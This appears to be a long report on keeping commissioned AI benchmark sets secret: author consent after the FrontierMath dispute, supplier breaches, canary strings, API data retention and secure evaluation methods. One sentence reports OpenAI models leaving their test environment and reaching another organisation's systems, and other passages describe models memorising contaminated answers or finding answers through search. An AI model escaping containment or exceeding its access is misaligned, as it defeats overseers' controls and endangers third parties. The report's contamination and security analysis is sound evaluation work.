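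These accounts are compatible if Epoch AI was allowed to say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI", though they differ on how much Epoch AI was responsible. Besiroglu mostly blamed the contract, although he added that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. In the clarification, Epoch AI conceded that it could have told every contributor about the industry funding but had not done so systematically. Neither account explains why contributors didn't learn about OpenAI's ownership and access until a month after the o3 launch.

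The withheld part of the set caused further confusion. Besiroglu described it as a "hold-out set" that OpenAI had not seen and that allowed independent checks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, then pointed out that Epoch AI was still developing it. He believed OpenAI's reported score, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems. According to the clarification, the withheld part would contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would own them and receive the questions but not the solutions. That is weaker protection than keeping the questions unseen, because mathematicians at OpenAI could in principle solve the problems themselves.

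Epoch AI's main assurance about the rest of the set was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on it. Critics asked why this was not in writing. A spoken agreement can be binding, but its terms are hard to prove and outsiders cannot read them. Critics also thought the promise was too narrow, because it did not stop OpenAI from using the test to choose between versions of a model. Some contributors had thought they were helping the public follow the progress of AI, and did not want to give one developer a target. Others might have asked for higher fees if they had known they were working for a company as well as a non-profit.

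Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*). Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI, any competitive advantage they gave it, and whether it had trained on the problems directly or used them to generate more training material.

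In a statement collected by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The researcher said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. This denial goes further than the verbal promise because it also covers choosing between versions. However, it applies to only two models, and outsiders could not check it directly. Comparing scores on the parts that OpenAI can and cannot see provides an indirect check.

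Epoch AI argued that a benchmark of this quality needs substantial resources, and that it had approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. It described OpenAI's ownership as typical of commissioned work, and stressed that it was free to publish results for any model. These are reasonable points about the funding, but the complaint about consent would stand even if OpenAI had kept every promise, because the mathematicians had decided to take part without knowing who would own and read their work.

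Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also said it would contact existing contributors individually. Its public disclosure has improved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and added that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results whatever they were.

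The access terms have changed too. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the answers for the other 20. Epoch AI is the sole owner of FrontierMath Open Problems. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot with a grant, which Epoch AI disclosed at the top of the announcement. Epoch AI also promised to sell access to the checking programs on the same terms to every buyer, and never exclusively. However, the original complaint was mainly about what each author learns before signing, which public notices do not show.

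### What authors need to know before they sign

The dispute suggests that, before they consent, authors should know every fact that might reasonably lead them to refuse, ask for more money or write something different. Suppose Company X, a developer, pays a hospital to commission 300 questions for a test of clinical reasoning. The hospital's agreement with each doctor should cover seven matters, in language a doctor can follow without a lawyer.

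The hospital should first tell authors who is funding the work, because many will judge everything else by it. It should name the company rather than say "an AI company", since an author may be happy to work for one developer and not for another. The hospital should also refuse any contract with Company X that would stop it from telling authors who the funder is.

> Only Company X is paying for this test, and it helped to choose the subjects. You may tell other people this, and so may we. If the funding changes, we will tell you before you send us another item. You may then stop writing and keep the fees you have earned.

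Authors also need to know who will read their work. The word "private" is too vague, because Epoch AI and its contributors could both call FrontierMath private and mean different things. A useful clause names who may read the questions and, separately, who may read the answers.

> Our reviewers will see your items and answers. Company X will receive the questions and answers for 200 of the 300 items, and nothing from the other 100. When we test a model over the internet, the company that runs it will receive the questions but not the answers.

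Besides banning training on the items, the clause on permitted uses should address using them to choose between versions of a model and writing imitations of them.

> Company X may use your items only to measure models that it has finished developing. It may not train models on them, use them to choose between versions of a model, or produce similar items from them. Company X has promised us this in writing, and we will show you the promise.

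This clause describes a promise by Company X, but Company X does not sign the doctor's agreement, so the hospital needs a matching clause in its own contract with the company. The hospital is better protected if it keeps the copyright and licenses the items to Company X only for evaluation, because a licensee that copies them for another purpose may infringe copyright as well as break its contract. If Company X insists on owning the items, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, the hospital can rely only on the contract. If the company wants to train on the items, the hospital should tell the doctors and let them set their price.

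The contract also needs a clause on credit. American copyright law gives writers no general right to be named, because it limits moral rights to visual art. UK law does give authors this right, but they have to assert it, which the 1988 Act lets them do in the assignment. They can also waive the right in signed writing, so they should check the standard terms for a waiver. Naming authors publicly carries some risk while the set is in use, because it shows outsiders whom to approach for the questions. It also links an author's reputation to the funder.

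> We will name you as a contributor when we publish the first results, unless you ask us not to. You assert your right to be identified as the author of your items. We will not reveal which items you wrote until we retire them.

An author can easily lose the right to reuse an idea by accident, because a broadly worded confidentiality agreement may restrict ideas that copyright does not. This is a serious risk for a mathematician who bases a problem on a technique from unfinished research. Epoch AI places no restriction on the research of people who contribute to FrontierMath Open Problems, even research on the problems they contributed. An organization with a secret test set cannot be quite as permissive, because a published paper could reveal an answer, but it can remove the affected problem instead of delaying the paper.

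> You may use the ideas, methods and results behind your items in your research, teaching and medical practice. You may not publish an item, its answer or a close copy while the test is in use. If your research is about to reveal an answer, tell us. We will withdraw the item, and you will keep your fee.

Without a retirement clause, an item can stay unpublished long after it stops being useful. The copyright owner has no general duty to publish it, and a British author who has assigned the copyright cannot force publication. The author may want to show the work to colleagues or employers, and readers may want to check old scores against the questions. A fixed release date protects the author even if the hospital loses interest or closes the project.

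> We will retire this test by 31 December 2029. Within six months of retiring it, we will publish your items under your name or return the rights to you. If we do neither, you may publish them yourself.

Doctors who write questions also have to consider personal data, which mathematicians can mostly ignore. Under European data-protection law, removing a patient's name is not enough if somebody could still identify the patient from the remaining details, and a rare disease combined with an age and a town may be enough to do so. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because the companies whose models the hospital tests still receive them, so it is safer to invent the patient. The hospital also holds personal data about its authors, including their payment details.

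> Invent the people in your items. Do not include details that could identify a real patient, even if you leave out the name. If a real case gave you the idea, tell us what you changed so a reviewer can check it. We will keep your contact and payment details only as long as the law requires, and we will not give them to Company X.

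## Keeping the set secret among authors, staff and suppliers

Many people handle each item before an evaluator first runs it on a model, and any of them can expose it by accident even if they honour a confidentiality agreement. They also leave copies in mailboxes, backups and shared folders, which remain there between test runs.

### Who holds the items

| Holder | What they usually hold | How it can leak |
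|---|---|---|
| Author | Their own items, solutions, notes and early drafts | A document with an open link, an email asking a colleague's opinion, a chatbot, a later talk or paper |
| Reviewer or solver | Dozens of items by many authors | Attachments left in a mailbox, a hard item passed on to a friend |
| Data supplier | Everything its authors submit | Open documents, stolen passwords, staff who leave for a competitor |
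| Evaluator | The whole set, with answers | Error logs, a public code repository, an example on a slide |
| Funder | Whatever the contract grants | Copies on internal drives from which staff also collect training data |

Some of these routes are easy to miss. A marking program that crashes may write the item it was processing into an error log, and some organisations send their logs to an outside monitoring company. A test file deleted from a code repository usually remains in the repository's history, so anyone can recover it if the evaluator later makes the repository public. An author may show a favourite problem at a seminar, and the organisers may then post the slides online.

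A chatbot can expose a draft to the public as well as to the company that runs it. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's AI app published shared conversations to a public feed, which Google indexed, and that many users did not realise this. An author who sends a colleague a link to such a conversation may let a crawler copy the draft.

A funder that is also a developer can make basic security mistakes, even though it has strong reasons to protect its secrets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that Anthropic had left unpublished material in an unsecured data store. The material was the company's own, but a commissioned set in the same store would have been just as exposed.

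Some people may also leak items for money. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), relayed claims from unnamed sources that companies buy questions to climb leaderboards, though it did not establish that any of the questions came from secret tests. But an author who has earned $1,000 for an item could be tempted to sell it again.

### Security failures at data suppliers

An evaluator can hire authors through a data supplier, a company that recruits experts, collects their work and pays them. A supplier may hold material from many clients, so one mistake can expose every client's material.

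Scale AI, one of the best-known suppliers, commissioned the GSM1k arithmetic problems and helped produce Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had used public Google Docs to manage projects for Google, Meta and xAI. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, anyone with the link could open the documents, and some were editable. Business Insider's journalists read thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. The documents reportedly contained instructions, training data and project materials, but there is no known evidence that they included items from a secret test.

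The breach at Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, began with LiteLLM, a free third-party library for connecting applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, explains that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and other credentials. The code was discovered and removed within hours, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. LiteLLM's developers suspect that the compromise of their library began with another tool, Trivy, according to TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach*.

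Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands" of affected companies, Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a security research group, says Mercor was the first to acknowledge this officially. A commissioner therefore cannot count on hearing promptly about a breach at a supplier.

A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. Reports of the amount ranged from hundreds of gigabytes to four terabytes. The hackers said it included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and stored files with video interviews and passports. The samples they published appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets, and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets had leaked.

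The stolen data could have included evaluation items, though none of this shows that it did. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor also sells model evaluation, and that about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models. An evaluator who hires such a supplier gives its items to a company that depends on the developers whose models the evaluator wants to test.

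A supplier that takes screenshots of an author's computer can also capture an item that the author is writing for somebody else, even if the author never uploads it. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists computer screenshots among the exposed contractor data. One of the lawsuits over the breach alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, according to an account on the website of BHRRC, a human rights organisation. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims.

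Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). Meta had not resumed the work by late July. Mercor was still in talks that month to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026), so fear of losing business may not be enough to keep a supplier careful.

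Departing employees can take documents without hacking. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale alleged a former executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor, the executive's new employer. Scale could sue without proving a break-in, and encryption would not have stopped an employee who was entitled to open the files.

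### Splitting the set

An evaluator can limit the damage from any leak by giving each person only the items they need. Suppose it commissions 300 items, five from each of 60 authors. Authors could upload their items straight to the evaluator's storage rather than to a shared folder that everyone on the project can open. Each item would then go to two blind solvers, one reviewer and two of the evaluator's six staff. The supplier would only recruit and pay people, and the funder would receive only scores.

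| Group | People | Who see each item in the shared folder | Who see each item in the split set | Items each person holds in the split set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 60 | 60 | 1 | 5 |
| Blind solvers | 12 | 12 | 2 | 50 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 6 | 1 | 50 |
| Supplier's staff | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator's staff | 6 | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Funder's staff | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **6** | |

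If each person has a chance q of leaking everything they hold in a given year, and these chances are independent, an item with h holders leaks with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)^h

If q is 1%, a value chosen only for illustration, each item has a 63% chance of leaking from the shared folder and a 6% chance of leaking from the split set. On average, about 190 items leak from the shared folder and 18 from the split set. At $2,200 per item, the figure from the earlier budget, replacing them would cost roughly $420,000 for the shared folder and $40,000 for the split set, provided the evaluator finds out which items leaked.

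Splitting the set hardly changes the chance that somebody leaks something. In the second arrangement, 84 people still hold at least one item, so the chance of some leak is 57%. The calculation also leaves out failures that affect many holders at once. The computer that runs the test needs every item, so an attacker who controls it can copy the whole set, even if the evaluator divided the items carefully among its staff.

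The arrangement also makes quality control harder. If no one can read the whole set, two authors may submit nearly the same problem without anyone noticing. Authors also lose the chance to improve one another's work. They had that chance at Epoch AI's symposium for FrontierMath's hardest tier, but more people necessarily saw some of the problems. A reasonable compromise is to let authors work together in small groups and record who saw each problem.

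### Answers, encryption, logs and marked copies

An evaluator can store the questions separately from the answers, so that a thief who copies only the question file still has to solve the items. This protects the set if each item takes a specialist days to solve, but helps very little if a good model can solve it in minutes. It does not protect against leaks by blind solvers, who work out the answers themselves.

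Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the items on a lost laptop, in a misdirected email or in a folder accidentally made public. Jacovi and colleagues recommend encrypting even published test files, because a model cannot learn the answers from scrambled text. Encryption fails when a stolen password gives an attacker both the file and the key, so the evaluator should keep the key in a separate account.

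An access log records who opened each item and when. It cannot stop a leak or show that somebody photographed the screen, but it can reveal an unusual download and reduce the number of people to question afterwards. In the split arrangement, six people could have leaked a given item, instead of a hundred. The log is useful only if everyone has their own account, because if anyone with the link can open a document, the log may show only anonymous visitors.

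To trace a leak more precisely, the evaluator can give readers slightly different versions of an item. If an item has two wordings, a leaked copy rules out about half its readers. Six items with two wordings each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so if 64 people read all six, each can receive a different combination, and anyone who leaks the full set can be identified. Tracing a single leaked item to one reader requires a separate wording for every reader. The evaluator should change only the wording, because a new number usually requires a new solution. Every model should be tested on the same standard version. The method fails if anyone rewrites the leaked item. A match also shows only whose copy leaked, and that reader may have been hacked.

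### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test-makers put in every file of a test. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks that researchers described in 2022. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the same one will practically never occur by accident. Test-makers tell developers the string, and the developers search their training data and discard every document that contains it.

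The developer needs only the string to do this, not the questions, so the method suits a secret set. Some later test-makers included the whole BIG-bench string in their own strings so that developers who had never heard of the new test would still filter the new test out.

But the string works only if the developer chooses to filter for it. Crawlers copy marked pages along with the rest, and outsiders cannot see what the developer removes afterward. The base version of GPT-4 could reproduce the BIG-bench string, and jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a finding that it could also reproduce large portions of the code for 4 of 19 BIG-bench tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, could reproduce the string too.

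*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from this that Google probably trained on a broad range of test data. That is too strong, because a model could have learned the string from blog posts about testing, where it also appears. Google has confirmed that it does not filter on canary strings and instead searches for the text of the tests. *Reasons to care about canary strings* argues that this method is weaker, but a commenter there with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that it is stronger, since it also catches questions that people copy without the string. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* recommends using both methods.

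Google's approach is reasonable for a published test, but for a secret one Google has no text to search for unless the evaluator hands over the questions. A developer that uses only this method therefore cannot filter out a leaked commissioned set, even if every file carries a canary.

Anthropic used both methods for Claude Opus 4.5. It dropped documents that contained a canary, and sometimes whole collections of associated documents. It also removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, and documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a test. A forum post with a single leaked question could pass the exact-match filter.

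Anthropic found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, a published American school mathematics competition, still in the training data. On one problem, which asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, Claude Opus 4.5 mistakenly arrived at 27,903/32,768. These numbers add up to 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorised. Anthropic later reported a score of 99.79% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 2025 competition, and warned that contamination may have inflated it.

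A canary string is most useful when a whole file leaks with the string still attached, as when somebody makes a code repository public. It does not help if an author retypes one question from memory. Anthropic advises people who use public tests to attach canaries to models' responses too. The same makes sense for a secret set's result files and error logs, because they often contain the questions.

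The evaluator can add a different second string to each person's copy and keep a private list of who received which. If a file appears online, the evaluator can look up its second string to find whose copy it came from. Every file still needs the shared string, because developers cannot filter for a string they have never seen.

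## Running the set on models over an API

An evaluator that has kept a question set private for months must still send the questions to developers to test their models over an API. How each developer then handles the text depends on the service, the settings and the developer's promises.

### What the evaluator sends and the developer keeps

Suppose a hospital wants to test a commercial model on a question about an invented patient. A program on the hospital's computer decrypts the question, adds instructions on how to answer, and puts the text into a request. The request also includes the model's name, settings such as temperature, and a key that identifies the hospital's account. It does not include the marking guide.

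Encryption protects the request as it crosses the internet, but the receiving computers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The decryption may involve a company other than the developer. OpenAI, for example, uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests to the special addresses it offers customers who want processing in the United States or Europe.

The developer's systems then check the text for signs of misuse, run the model and return the response. Several copies of the text can remain afterwards. A cache holds partly processed text so that the model can handle a repeated passage faster, and OpenAI deletes this cache within 24 hours. Some features save whole conversations so that customers can continue them or collect results later. An abuse log records prompts and responses so that the developer can investigate misuse.

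Convenient features tend to leave the most copies of the data. OpenAI's evaluation tool and its batch service, which processes many requests together, store data until the customer deletes it, and neither qualifies for OpenAI's zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a 29-day storage period for batch jobs and also excludes them from zero retention. For a secret set, it is safer to send each question as a plain request with storage turned off.

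Marking can also expose the answers. A program on the hospital's own computer can check a number or a drug name against the stored answer, but evaluators often use a second model to mark longer responses. The second model's developer then receives the complete item, as in an audit by a commercial model, unless the hospital runs an open model on its own computers.

The earlier budget for 300 items assumed 20 models and four runs each, so every item would be sent 80 times. The number of companies matters more than the number of requests, since a developer learns little from a second copy of an item. However, if the developer has already deleted the old copies, a new run starts a new retention period.

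Jacovi and colleagues assumed that developers could not tell test items from other requests. That assumption is doubtful if a well-known evaluator sends 300 hard questions in an hour from an account in its own name. An account under another name would attract less attention, but would make it harder for the evaluator to negotiate special handling.

### Why hiding the answers helps less than it seems

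A developer that has a question can pay someone to answer it. At the earlier budget of three hours at $100 an hour for a blind solution, two independent solutions to each of 300 items would cost $180,000, about a fifth of what the evaluator spent on the set.

The developer's own model may supply the answer for much less. An abuse log contains responses as well as questions, so whenever the model answers correctly, the log holds a complete item. The developer can often identify the correct answer by looking for one that recurs. Suppose a model solves a hard numerical problem in three attempts out of ten and gives a different wrong number in each of the other seven. The correct number is then the only one that appears more than once. Training on it could raise the model's success rate on that problem from 30% to nearly 100%. If the developer keeps the questions, a stronger model can also solve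 them later.

All of this can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, since the developer may not know that a question came from a test. Hiding the answers adds little protection once models can solve most of the items, as they now can with FrontierMath.

### What developers promise paying customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to train on paying API customers' text by default. OpenAI's promise dates from 1 March 2023 and excludes customers who opt in.

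An evaluator's staff can give a provider permission to train on the set without realizing it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may train on a session if a user sends feedback, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* describes an option to contribute saved requests and responses, which moves them from the paid terms to the free ones and allows training and human review. An evaluator should forbid staff to use either feature with a secret set.

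Storage periods vary more. According to *Abuse monitoring*, Google keeps prompts and responses from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect misuse. Google Cloud sells the same models on different terms, set out in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Anthropic's stated default is deletion within 30 days in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but in its technical documentation the default is not to keep conversations at all, except for its strongest models. An evaluator should plan for 30 days unless its contract gives a shorter period.

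| Service | Training on customers' text | Usual storage | Text flagged as possible misuse | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | With OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Only with permission | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | By agreement, but not normally for the strongest models |
| Google Gemini API, paid | None by default | 55 days | Staff may read it | More readily available through Google Cloud |
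| Google Cloud | Only with permission | Up to 24 hours in a cache | Up to 90 days | If the customer avoids or turns off certain features |

The 90-day figure comes from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. It applies to customers on the standard online terms. By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging.

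The most likely reason for someone at the developer to read an item is that an automated safety check flagged it. Anthropic limits this access to a small group of approved reviewers and records every instance in a log that they cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). But it may keep flagged text for two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Items that test dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or working with a pathogen, are the most likely to be flagged, and the evaluator may have the strongest reasons to keep them secret. The evaluator should agree on special handling with the developer before sending any of these items.

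### Zero retention and its limits

Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer stores neither the question nor the response after processing the request. This greatly reduces the chance that either will later be used for training, because there is normally no stored copy to train on. The evaluator still has to trust the developer to keep the agreement.

The best models are often the hardest to test this way. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. Anthropic says this is because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question. An evaluator who runs each item several times, or changes names and numbers to check for memorised templates, produces a similar pattern.

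Anthropic temporarily offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for "their own internal business applications". An outside evaluation may not qualify, so the evaluator should ask. Anthropic intends to replace this arrangement with one that lets customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems would still search the records for misuse, but they would report their findings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff would not need to read the text.

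OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar approach. Automated checks look for patterns across requests stored on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI staff learn only the type and severity of any problem found. OpenAI can still withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. An evaluator should therefore confirm that zero retention still applies before each round of testing.

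A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT conversations and API traffic, but not API customers with zero-retention agreements. A district judge upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside. The order did not permit training on the data. Still, an evaluator who ran a secret set through the API that summer without a zero-retention agreement could no longer count on OpenAI deleting the items after 30 days.

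### DeepSeek's terms

The Chinese developer DeepSeek makes weaker public commitments. Its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) governs its API, while separate general terms govern its chat products. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a blog post by cncsmonster, quotes a clause in the general terms that lets the company use inputs and outputs to improve its technology, after removing identifying details, unless the user opts out. In the Chinese version of the post, *DeepSeek API 会用我的数据训练模型吗?*, cncsmonster found no equivalent promise in the API terms.

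DeepSeek has not promised to keep API requests out of training, though this does not show that it trains on them. Outsiders have little evidence either way. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing what usage data it trains on. The general privacy policy that DeepSeek published in February 2025, and has since replaced, set no fixed storage period. An evaluator should get written terms on training and deletion before using the API. Many DeepSeek models can also be downloaded, so an evaluator can often run the set without sending it to the company.

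### Free tiers, chat products and resellers

An evaluator can lose most of these protections by using the same model through a different service. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google may use text from the free tier to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and human reviewers may read and annotate it. Google disconnects the text from the customer's account before reviewers see it, which protects the customer's privacy but not the secrecy of a test question. Google warns customers not to submit confidential information. The paid-tier terms apply to people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom even on the free tier, so two colleagues in different countries could send the same item under different rules.

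Chat products often keep conversations longer than APIs do. Anthropic stores consumer chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. A paid chat subscription is not a paid API account, and an evaluator's zero-retention agreement for the API does not cover an author's personal chats.

Using a reseller adds at least one more company that may hold the items. Google Cloud sells access to some Claude and GPT models, and for the most capable of them it logs all prompts and responses and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic says the retained text stays within Google's cloud, but Google Cloud requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing of this data with Anthropic. An evaluator should find out what the sharing covers before assuming that only one company holds its items.

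DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, passes batch requests for OpenAI and Anthropic models to those developers, whose storage rules then apply. It also offers a tool that sends one request to every model on a panel, which is convenient for comparing models but could expose an item to several developers at once.

### Exposure that researchers have counted

Balloccu and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how much test data researchers had given to closed models. They found 255 papers from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release and kept the 212 that were relevant. For each one, they worked out how the researchers had accessed the model, which datasets they had used and how many samples they had sent. In 90 of these papers (about 42%), the researchers had used the chat website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations. These 90 papers account for the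 4.7 million samples mentioned earlier.

The count shows that the samples were sent to OpenAI, because the papers describe what was sent. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, which Balloccu and colleagues could only infer from a policy that permitted it. OpenAI might have discarded most of the samples or trained on all of them. Many of the datasets were already public, so a model could have learned them from the web anyway. With a secret set, though, a single careless session might be the only exposure.

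The figures show that researchers who care about clean tests can expose test items on a large scale simply by using the most convenient service. They cover a period when many researchers used the chat website and developers offered few controls, so they don't measure how many items leak this way now.

### Models that search the web

Developers increasingly let models search the web while answering, which exposes test items to more companies and lets models find the answers to public tests. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied the second problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using AI agents that searched for information while answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They checked the agents' logs for pages that contained the test itself.

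For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, and they often acknowledged this in their reasoning. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the overall score fell by less than half a point. The leading models on Humanity's Last Exam can be so close that a one-point change alters their order. Blocking Hugging Face may not be enough, since further experiments suggested that other sites could also reveal answers.

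All three tests were public, but with a secret set the greater danger is that the model reveals the questions to outsiders. To diagnose the hospital's invented patient, a model might search for the exact combination of symptoms that makes the case original. The search company then receives the core of the item, and any website the model opens receives a request that may reveal it too. Anthropic warns that websites may keep the addresses its models fetch. The operators of any outside tools the model uses follow their own data storage rules.

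The data retention terms for Google's search feature vary by platform. With the Gemini API, Google stores the prompt, any accompanying material and the response for 30 days, and may use them to debug the feature. On Google Cloud, it keeps search queries derived from the prompt for up to three days without linking them to the customer. Customers cannot turn off this storage, and Google directs those who need zero retention to a separate search product.

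The evaluator should turn search off unless the test is meant to measure search. In that case, the evaluator can provide a fixed collection of pages on its own computer, which also gives every model the same material. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording what each model could reach in each run and reading the transcripts for signs that it found an answer instead of working it out. They do not count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because that works only if the model follows the instruction.

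Reading those transcripts may require permission. Google's terms forbid customers to "analyze" or "otherwise learn from" answers based on its search results, and let them store those answers for only a few purposes. Read literally, these terms could rule out the review that Angulo and colleagues recommend.

Cutting off the network is a stronger control, but it can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and gained access to another organisation's systems.

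### Keeping the questions from the developer

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast API testing with the SAT, whose candidates can remember only a little of the test. Each API request gives the developer the full question. To prevent this, the evaluator has to run the model where the questions are kept or stop the developer's computers from revealing what they process.

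The simplest method is to download an open model and run it on the evaluator's own computers with no internet connection, so the developer never receives the items. But the hardware can be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so it needs at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An evaluator could rent a hosted copy instead. DigitalOcean (2026) runs DeepSeek models on its own infrastructure and promises not to store agents' inputs or outputs. That keeps the items away from DeepSeek but gives them to DigitalOcean. Most of the strongest models cannot be downloaded.

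A developer can also send a closed model to the evaluator. NIST has tested face-recognition software this way for years. Companies submit their programs, and NIST runs them under the same conditions on photographs the companies cannot see. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after the test. The arrangement works partly because NIST is a government agency with no product to sell. Doing the same with a leading language model would be much harder, since anyone who copied its parameters could run it without paying the developer. The evaluator would need security good enough to protect one of the developer's most valuable assets.

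Rajore and colleagues proposed in 2024 that technology could reduce the need for either side to trust the other. One of their options is secure hardware, a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor also issues a signed statement (an attestation) that identifies the program it has loaded. The evaluator checks this statement and sends the items encrypted so that only the approved program can read them. The program runs the model and releases the result.

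The evaluator must inspect the program beforehand, because the processor would also protect a program that copied the questions. The evaluator must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such chips. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1. The trial showed that the method can work in practice, but not whether a developer would trust the hardware with a secret model, because Llama's parameters are public.

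Encrypted computation removes the need for a trusted chip. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking parts and gives one part to each of two computers. For example, 7 could become 52 and −45, and 5 could become 20 and −15. One computer adds 52 and 20 to get 72, the other adds −45 and −15 to get −60, and the two results add up to 12. Neither computer has seen the 7 or the 5. Multiplication is harder because the computers must exchange messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. The method is therefore far too slow for routine tests of the largest models.

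*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) suggests releasing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. As a model reads a question, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. The model needs only these lists and one further intermediate result to begin its answer, whereas ordinary training needs the tokens themselves. The paper therefore proposes releasing the lists and withholding the text. Models other than the one that computed the lists would need an approximate translation, because each model represents text differently.

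This form is probably not secret enough for a commissioned set. In a standard model, the first layer's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so anyone with that model's parameters could compute them for every token in the vocabulary and recover the question by finding the matches. Commercial APIs also generally accept text, not these lists.

Finally, an outside evaluator's staff can bring the items into the developer's offices, run them on a restricted system and check that ordinary logging is off. They can test models before release and may be able to inspect records that an API customer never sees. But the questions still pass through the developer's hardware, and an administrator might be able to get around the restrictions. The evaluator also depends on the developer for continued access, which could make it reluctant to publish an embarrassing score.

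| Arrangement | Who could read the questions | Main cost | Trust required |
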